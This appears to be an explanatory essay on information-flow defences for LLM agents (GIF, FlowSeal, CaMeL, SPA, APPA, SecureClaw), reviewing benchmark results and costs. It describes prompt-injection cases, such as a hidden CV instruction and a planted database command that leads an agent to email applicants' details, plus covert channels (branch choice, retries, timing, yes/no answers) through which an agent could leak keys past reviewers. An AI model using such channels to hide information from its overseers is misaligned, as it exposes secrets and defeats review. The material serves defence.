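*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to make such estimates. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. GIF estimates how much small random changes to the numbers for one passage would shift the model's probabilities for the next token. If the probabilities would barely change, little information is flowing from that passage.

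Let U be the random change, τ its variance and Y the next token. The matrix M describes how strongly changes in each direction affect the probabilities, and Id is the identity matrix. Štorek and colleagues prove that

I(U;Y) ≤ ½ log₂ det(Id + τM) + o(τ) as τ → 0.

The left side is the mutual information between the change and the token. The first term on the right is GIF's score, and o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The proof is verified in Lean. In practice, the software estimates a simpler quantity from the same matrix, because calculating M in full would be too slow.

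In one example, an agent screens job applications, and a CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate. GIF attributed 82 bits of flow to the instruction, 27 to the company's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the text. A policy could block the recommendation because the applicant's text had more influence than the hiring criteria.

On three benchmarks covering prompt injection and privacy leaks, GIF found nearly all the harmful flows. It also helped a small language model, Qwen 3 8B, decide which flows to allow. Together they matched or beat the much larger GPT-5.5 at up to 81 times lower cost. Scores from a small model could also replace those from a model 200 times its size, which is useful when a company can't inspect the larger model.

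The theorem covers only tiny changes around one particular prompt and their effect on a single token, and it assumes that the model responds smoothly to them. A secret usually changes in larger steps, for instance when one company's name replaces another. If the agent uses a helper function only when it sees one specific name, a tiny change to the numbers representing that name may have almost no effect. GIF would then measure little flow, even though swapping the name would change the proposal. The 82-bit figure is useful for comparing passages, but it is not an upper limit on what an observer could learn. Štorek and colleagues used rankings instead of raw scores when comparing methods.

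*Sightline* (2026) describes a rival method that also keeps only the labels of inputs that seem to have affected an action. On an agent running Qwen3-8B, it removed 50% of the label creep and missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. It let no attacks through in a test of an integrity policy, while GIF and two other methods let through between 0.3 and 1.0 attacks on average. Even this low miss rate matters for secrets, because if each night's run had an independent 3.9% chance of losing a label it needed, the chance of at least one such failure in 100 nights would be about 98%.

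### A model as the judge

A company can also keep strict labels and let a second language model decide when to make an exception. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system for personal assistants that works this way. FlowSeal labels each sensitive record with its owner, based on where the record came from. Software outside the agent intercepts every attempt to write or share something and checks who would receive it. If protected data might reach someone who isn't entitled to it, the second model compares the records with the proposed output and decides whether the output reveals them.

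The judge never sees the agent's conversation, so an outsider can't use it to obtain an exception. The agent can't skip the check either, because the software controls when the judge runs. In tests with eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal kept leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. Against one attack, it cut the rate from 52.2% to 0.5%. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the five other defences tested. In a trial with live Gmail and Notion accounts, nothing leaked, whereas an earlier defence had leaked 34.7% of the items.

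Shim and colleagues assume that the agent is honest and that outsiders try to manipulate it through ordinary requests. They leave prompt injection and side channels out of scope. They prove that protected data can reach a less protected destination only through controlled declassification, but the proof can't show that the judge's decisions are correct.

Such a judge is clearly better at catching accidental leaks than a scanner that looks for passwords, because it can recognise a paraphrase. It is much less suited to catching an agent that hides information in its choices. If it compared the overnight billing fix with the customer log, it would find no customer's name in either version of the code.

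## Agents split in two: keeping secrets from the part that writes proposals

The agent's choice between two versions of the overnight billing fix can reveal something about the customer log only because the agent has read it. A company can stop the choice from depending on the log by splitting the agent into a reader, which sees the log but can't write proposals, and a writer, which writes proposals but never sees the log. The reader can pass information to the writer only in a narrow form, such as a yes or no.

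For the billing fix, trusted software might ask the reader which of the product's 16 modules the complaints concern and which of eight kinds of fault they describe. The two answers carry at most 4 + 3 = 7 bits. If the answers are the invoicing module and a rounding problem, the writer can find the bug in the source code and fix it. The writer might put the calculation in a helper function or leave it where it is, but a company's name in the log can't affect that choice unless it changes one of the two answers.

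### One request in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, splits an agent this way. Google DeepMind designed it to stop prompt injection by keeping untrusted text away from the part that plans, and the same separation keeps confidential text away from that part. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that the design builds on a pattern he proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a *privileged* model plans the work and can use tools but never sees the data, while a *quarantined* model reads the data but has no tools.

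In Willison's example, a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. The privileged model, which sees only the request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends a reminder with a fixed subject and text.
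2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and stores it in a variable. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe, each value carries a label that records where it came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address, which the interpreter stores in another variable. The address inherits the restrictions on the email.
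4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool. If the recipient is trusted, the message goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

The privileged model wrote the subject and text before the program read the email, so only the recipient's address can come from the email. An instruction planted there might cause the quarantined model to return an attacker's address, which was a flaw in Willison's original pattern. CaMeL's labels let the interpreter detect that the address came from an untrusted source. The choice of recipient can also carry a hidden message, because choosing among 1,024 trusted addresses can convey 10 bits.

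A plan can also contain branches. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that data can determine which prewritten branch runs but can't add a new one. An observer who can tell k branches apart may learn up to log₂ k bits.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe three side channels that labels on data don't close. If a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the website's owner can count the visits. If a program fails only when a secret meets some condition, the failure reveals one bit, as in the retry loop that Garby and Gordon examined. A program's running time may also depend on a secret. Tallam and Miller suggest blocking visible actions inside loops that depend on secrets, returning errors as ordinary results so that the program handles success and failure alike, and padding sensitive operations so that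 they always take the same time. These measures resemble the fixed schedules that close timing channels elsewhere, and they likewise add delay.

### What the separation costs, and where it breaks

Tallam and Miller report a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark. More recently, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so the drop comes from the separation alone. The planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing that output.

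They also found that a team of agents can lack this split as a whole even when each agent has it. In their demonstration, an orchestrator agent got information about job applicants from a database agent and told a messaging agent to send a summary to Julie. Each agent ran CaMeL. The orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent, whose planner treated those instructions as if a trusted user had written them. A command hidden in the database therefore reached that planner, which added a step to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

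The run without an attack is just as informative about secrecy. In that run, the messaging agent's planner copied the applicants' names into its program, so it had seen the private data. Anything it wrote afterward could depend on those names.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data to the next agent separately. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keep their labels. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. On the industrial tasks, the extra separation lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average.

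### SPA: planning across several requests

When an agent remembers earlier work, a planner that looks at the old results sees any secrets they contain. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) therefore stores each result in three parts: the value, its security label, and a description of what it represents. A later planner sees only the description, which an earlier planner wrote before the value existed. If Monday's plan fetched an invoice, Tuesday's planner can plan to use the invoice without reading it.

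SPA calls the planner once per request. The planner must produce a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, and a checker examines the whole plan before any tool runs. Let C be how secret something is and I how trustworthy it is. Data may flow from a source s to a destination d only if

C(s) ⊑ C(d) and I(d) ⊑ I(s),

where ⊑ means "no higher than". Secret data can therefore go only to places cleared for it, and untrustworthy data can't drive an action that requires better. SPA's guarantee is this rule and the checker that enforces it, rather than a theorem about what an observer can learn.

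The rule also covers choices that depend on secret data. If a key's first bit decides which service a plan restarts, both possible restarts inherit the key's label, and the checker rejects the plan if either tool isn't cleared for data with that label. FIDES's guarantee of explicit secrecy would allow such a plan.

Checking in advance also means that a rejection reveals nothing about a secret value, because the checker's verdict depends on labels and not on the data. An approved plan can still fail while running, for instance because a file lacks an expected field. SPA stores results only after a request succeeds, so the next planner might infer something from a missing description.

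SPA stopped all 949 attacks on AgentDojo, but the same planner without label checks let through only four. The checks lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version that spreads each task over several requests, the share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the loss to the rule about trustworthiness, because ordinary tasks often use outside text in an important action. Enforcing secrecy alone would probably reduce completion less. An optional mode that also hides the descriptions of installed tools from the planner completed only 6.7% of AgentDojo tasks.

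### APPA: disposable branches

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single agent but lets it create a temporary copy of itself, called a branch, to read something sensitive. The branch starts with the main agent's conversation and label. Before the branch reads anything, the main agent fixes the form of the answer. The answer can be, for example, yes or no, a whole number within a range, or a choice from a closed list, but not free text. Software checks the answer's form and discards the branch's conversation.

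In one of their examples, a branch reads a public support page and returns a ticket number, a severity and the affected component. If there are 65,536 possible ticket numbers, four severities and 32 components, one answer can carry 16 + 2 + 5 = 23 bits.

Under their theorem, nothing a branch reads changes the main agent's label while the branch is running. If the agent abandons the branch, its label stays as it was. If the branch returns a value, the agent's label takes on that value's restrictions, and no approval carries over between the branch and the agent. The theorem doesn't specify how restrictive the value's label should be. Kravchenko and colleagues stress that even an answer from a closed list is a low-bandwidth channel, so a company that gives it a more permissive label than the file it came from is declassifying information. They exclude covert channels from a malicious model.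 Discarding a branch doesn't undo its effects on outside systems.

Across two benchmarks and three models, no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt. On one benchmark, Bench-Corp, it completed 88% to 90% of tasks with each model. Agents without enforcement completed 90% to 92.5%, but 30% to 39.5% of the attacks on them succeeded. The small gap in completion rates is encouraging, but Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp to exercise the mechanisms APPA provides. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, removing the branches cut the completion rate from 88% to 56.5%.

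### SecureClaw: references and short summaries

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) assumes that an attacker may control the whole agent. When the agent asks for protected data, a trusted gateway keeps the data and returns a reference, such as INV_42 for an invoice, with a short summary of the vendor, amount and due date. The agent can propose sending INV_42 to a colleague. A policy engine approves that exact request, and a separate executor checks the approval before retrieving and sending the invoice.

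Three of their theorems bear on secrecy and approval. The first is that the executor performs only the exact request that the policy engine approved, and only once, which is similar to Kodathala and colleagues' effect binding. The second is that an agent given references but no summaries learns nothing about the stored values beyond harmless details such as their type, unless it guesses a valid reference that it was never given. If 1,000 references are in use, each with 128 random bits, an agent that makes a million guesses has about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of finding one.

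The third theorem allows for summaries. For two possible secrets v₀ and v₁, let Δ be the distance between the summaries they produce. It is 0 if the summaries are identical and 1 if anyone can always tell them apart. Apart from the tiny chance of a lucky guess, the agent's advantage in telling two sets of secrets apart over m reads is at most

min(1, Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ).

Ma and Schmid tested 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one sensitive place. The summaries matched for 87 pairs and differed for 35. The summaries reliably hid email addresses and account numbers, but they revealed any difference within the first 512 characters of ordinary text. A single such difference makes the bound 1, which means it guarantees no protection. A field of 512 characters from an alphabet of 64 could hold 3,072 bits, so these summaries can carry a lot of information despite their length limit.

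With GPT-4o mini, the share of AgentDojo runs in which attacks succeeded fell from 31.48% to 0.64%, and the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. On AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks, the leak rate fell from 93.95% to 3.23%. Fifteen of the 16 remaining leaks were in the agent's final answer, the output most like a proposal.

| Design | What the planner learns from protected data | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without the protection | Tasks completed with it |
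| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPA, on AgentDojo | Descriptions written before the data arrived | 0 of 949 | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| APPA, on Bench-Corp | Answers of a fixed form, if it uses a branch | 0 of 600 | 90–92.5% | 88–90% |
| SecureClaw, on AgentDojo | References and short summaries | 4 of 629 | 70.1% | 60.8% |

The rows use different models, tasks and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the designs. None of the scores measures how much information the permitted answers and summaries carried, so a company would have to measure that itself.

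### Twenty yes-or-no answers

That count is easy if the reader may only say yes or no. Suppose a company has 20 configuration files containing encryption keys and the certificates that prove its servers' identity. An agent is supposed to propose renewing certificates that have expired. For each file, the reader answers whether it contains an expired certificate. The writer receives the 20 answers and proposes renewing the certificates in, say, files 3, 11 and 17.

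The answers have 2²⁰ (about a million) possible combinations, so the writer receives at most 20 bits. If each file has a 5% chance of containing an expired certificate, independently of the others, honest answers release about 5.7 bits on average.

Let s be the contents of the files and a(s) the 20 answers. The writer's other inputs are public data and random numbers, which don't depend on s. For every proposal o, therefore,

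P(o | s₁) = P(o | s₂) whenever a(s₁) = a(s₂).

This is noninterference with an exception for the answers. If the company replaced every key in the files but the same certificates had expired, each possible proposal would be just as likely as before. That holds for the wording, the order of the renewals and any comment the writer adds, even if the writer is trying to leak secrets. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to check proposals for hidden information about the keys.

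The guarantee fails if any other information gets from the reader to the writer. If the reader can also crash, each question has three outcomes, and 20 questions can carry 31.7 bits. Trusted software can prevent this by releasing all answers together at a set time and recording a missing answer as a yes, which at worst prompts an unnecessary check.

The 20-bit limit holds even if the reader is dishonest, but its answers may then be false. A language model that follows a planted instruction might answer with the first 20 bits of a key. If it ran every night, it could leak a 128-bit key in a week. Checking a certificate's expiry date doesn't take a language model, so a company could instead use a short conventional program that can do nothing else.

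The company also has to decide who chooses the questions. If the reader could choose each one from a list of 1,024 after seeing the files, each choice could reveal up to 10 bits in addition to the one-bit answer. Twenty questions could then release 220 bits, more than enough for the key. The exception in the guarantee would also lose its meaning, because the secret would affect what counted as an exception.

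The writer can choose the questions without raising the limit, as long as it hasn't seen the secret. Even if each question depends on earlier answers, there are only 2²⁰ possible sequences of answers. But a writer under an outsider's control could ask whether the key's first bit is 1, then its second, and so on, or use 20 questions to single out one customer among a million. A fixed list of questions, or one that a person approves before the reader opens the files, controls which 20 bits get out as well as how many.

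Some answers shouldn't be released at all. A one-bit answer can reveal that the Lyon office is closing, and a public list of expired certificates could help an attacker choose a target. The split at least makes the release explicit, because a reviewer can look at 20 answers before the writer starts and decide whether it should have them.

### Filling in the secret after approval

For some tasks, the writer doesn't need any answers. Suppose an agent wants to run a database backup, which requires a password. It proposes running the backup with credential CRED_7. A reviewer approves the proposal, and trusted code then looks up the password and passes it to the database. For any two passwords k₁ and k₂ and every proposal o,

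P(o | k₁) = P(o | k₂),

with no exception for answers. Neither the proposal nor its author depends on the password. A stranger who downloaded the proposal from a queue of rejected ones would find only the reference.

The reference must not depend on the secret. In SecureClaw, it is an unpredictable identifier that the gateway uses to look up the value, and it contains no hash or encrypted copy of the value. If it were an ordinary hash of a four-digit PIN, anyone who saw it could find the PIN by hashing all 10,000 possibilities and comparing the results.

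The executor must also limit where each secret may go. Otherwise an agent could propose posting CRED_7 as a public comment, and a hurried reviewer who saw no password in the proposal might approve it. SecureClaw stores a list of permitted destinations with each reference, and its executor blocks sending the secret anywhere else.

The executor is safest if it only copies the secret into place. If a proposal could make it restart a service only when the key's first bit is 1, the restart would reveal that bit even though the proposal didn't contain it. An observer may also learn whether the backup succeeded, and so perhaps whether the password was valid. SecureClaw sends the agent refusals in fixed wording with a general reason, which limits what the agent can learn by trying again.

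This method suits any task that uses a secret without interpreting it, such as logging in to a database, sending a complete file to someone entitled to read it, or replacing an old key with one that trusted code has generated. SecureClaw's theorem about references covers these tasks, but its benchmark results don't. Ma and Schmid ran all their benchmarks with summaries because many of the tasks required the agent to read.

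A summary of a confidential incident can't work this way, because it has to depend on what happened. If a person wrote the summary and trusted code only inserted it after approval, the agent would contribute nothing. A company could instead have the reader fill in a form. With 64 services, four levels of severity, 32 possible durations and eight kinds of cause, the form carries at most 6 + 2 + 5 + 3 = 16 bits. That is enough for a status page notice, but not for an engineer who needs to know how the failure spread. To give her those details, the reader has to write free text, and the company must either restrict the text to people entitled to the incident report or have someone review it for release.

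### Objections

One objection to split agents is that they finish less work, and SPA's results support it. Part of this loss should shrink as models improve, since CaMeL reduced the work finished by the two strongest models less than the average. Better documentation also helps. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe each tool's output format so that the planner could write code for it in advance, but a company needs to write each description only once. Even a stronger model, though, can't plan around facts that are withheld from it. If the right next step depends on an unexpected detail in a log, someone must already have thought of a question that would reveal it.

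The split also slows the agent down. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences. Tallam and Miller estimate that a task in which the quarantined model reads ten emails can take more than ten seconds. They consider that too long for a customer waiting in a chat, but the delay hardly matters for an agent that works overnight.

Another objection is that somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL's designers acknowledged this burden. Willison, who admires the system, says that any scheme requiring ordinary users to think about security policies makes him nervous. In CaMeL, each tool has its own policy, written as a Python function. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools would end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

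Several newer designs reduce this work. SPA applies one rule everywhere, so a company only has to label its tools. APPA lets a company start with unlabelled tools and treats their output as unknown. It blocks an action only when the action needs a label that nobody has supplied. Nikolaou and colleagues add a tool that checks each CaMeL plan against rules about the order of events, such as "never disconnect a computer before the response team has approved it". If a plan breaks a rule, the tool shows the planner how, and the planner can try again. This feedback can't leak secrets, because the program hasn't read any data yet.

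Labelling mistakes remain dangerous because an unmarked secret goes straight to the writer. Ma and Schmid found that failing to mark protected fields increased leaks, while marking too many did little harm in the range they tested. This suggests marking data as secret when in doubt, at least where the agent can work with references to it.

The guarantees also depend on the software that enforces them. A bug in CaMeL's interpreter or SecureClaw's gateway could expose every secret at once, and SecureClaw's theorems assume that the gateway, data store, policy engine and executor are sound. But these are conventional programs with a precise job, so engineers can test them, and sometimes verify them, in ways that aren't possible for a language model. Ma and Schmid sent their executor 25 forged, altered or repeated requests, and it refused them all while accepting four legitimate ones. Garby and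 Gordon show that a CaMeL-style planner can run in LLMbda, whose noninterference theorem then applies to it.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, a system that requires a company to trust less new software than CaMeL does. CaMeL needs a custom interpreter, whereas TACIT relies on the standard compiler for the programming language Scala, which programmers outside AI already use. Before an agent's code runs, the compiler rejects it if a function that handles classified data could print that data, write it to a file or send it over the network.

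A trusted component's records also need protection. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* has agents submit proposals to a component that permanently logs every decision, but it treats the log's confidentiality as out of scope. An executor that fills in a password after approval should log the reference CRED_7 instead of the password, or anyone who can read the log will have the password.
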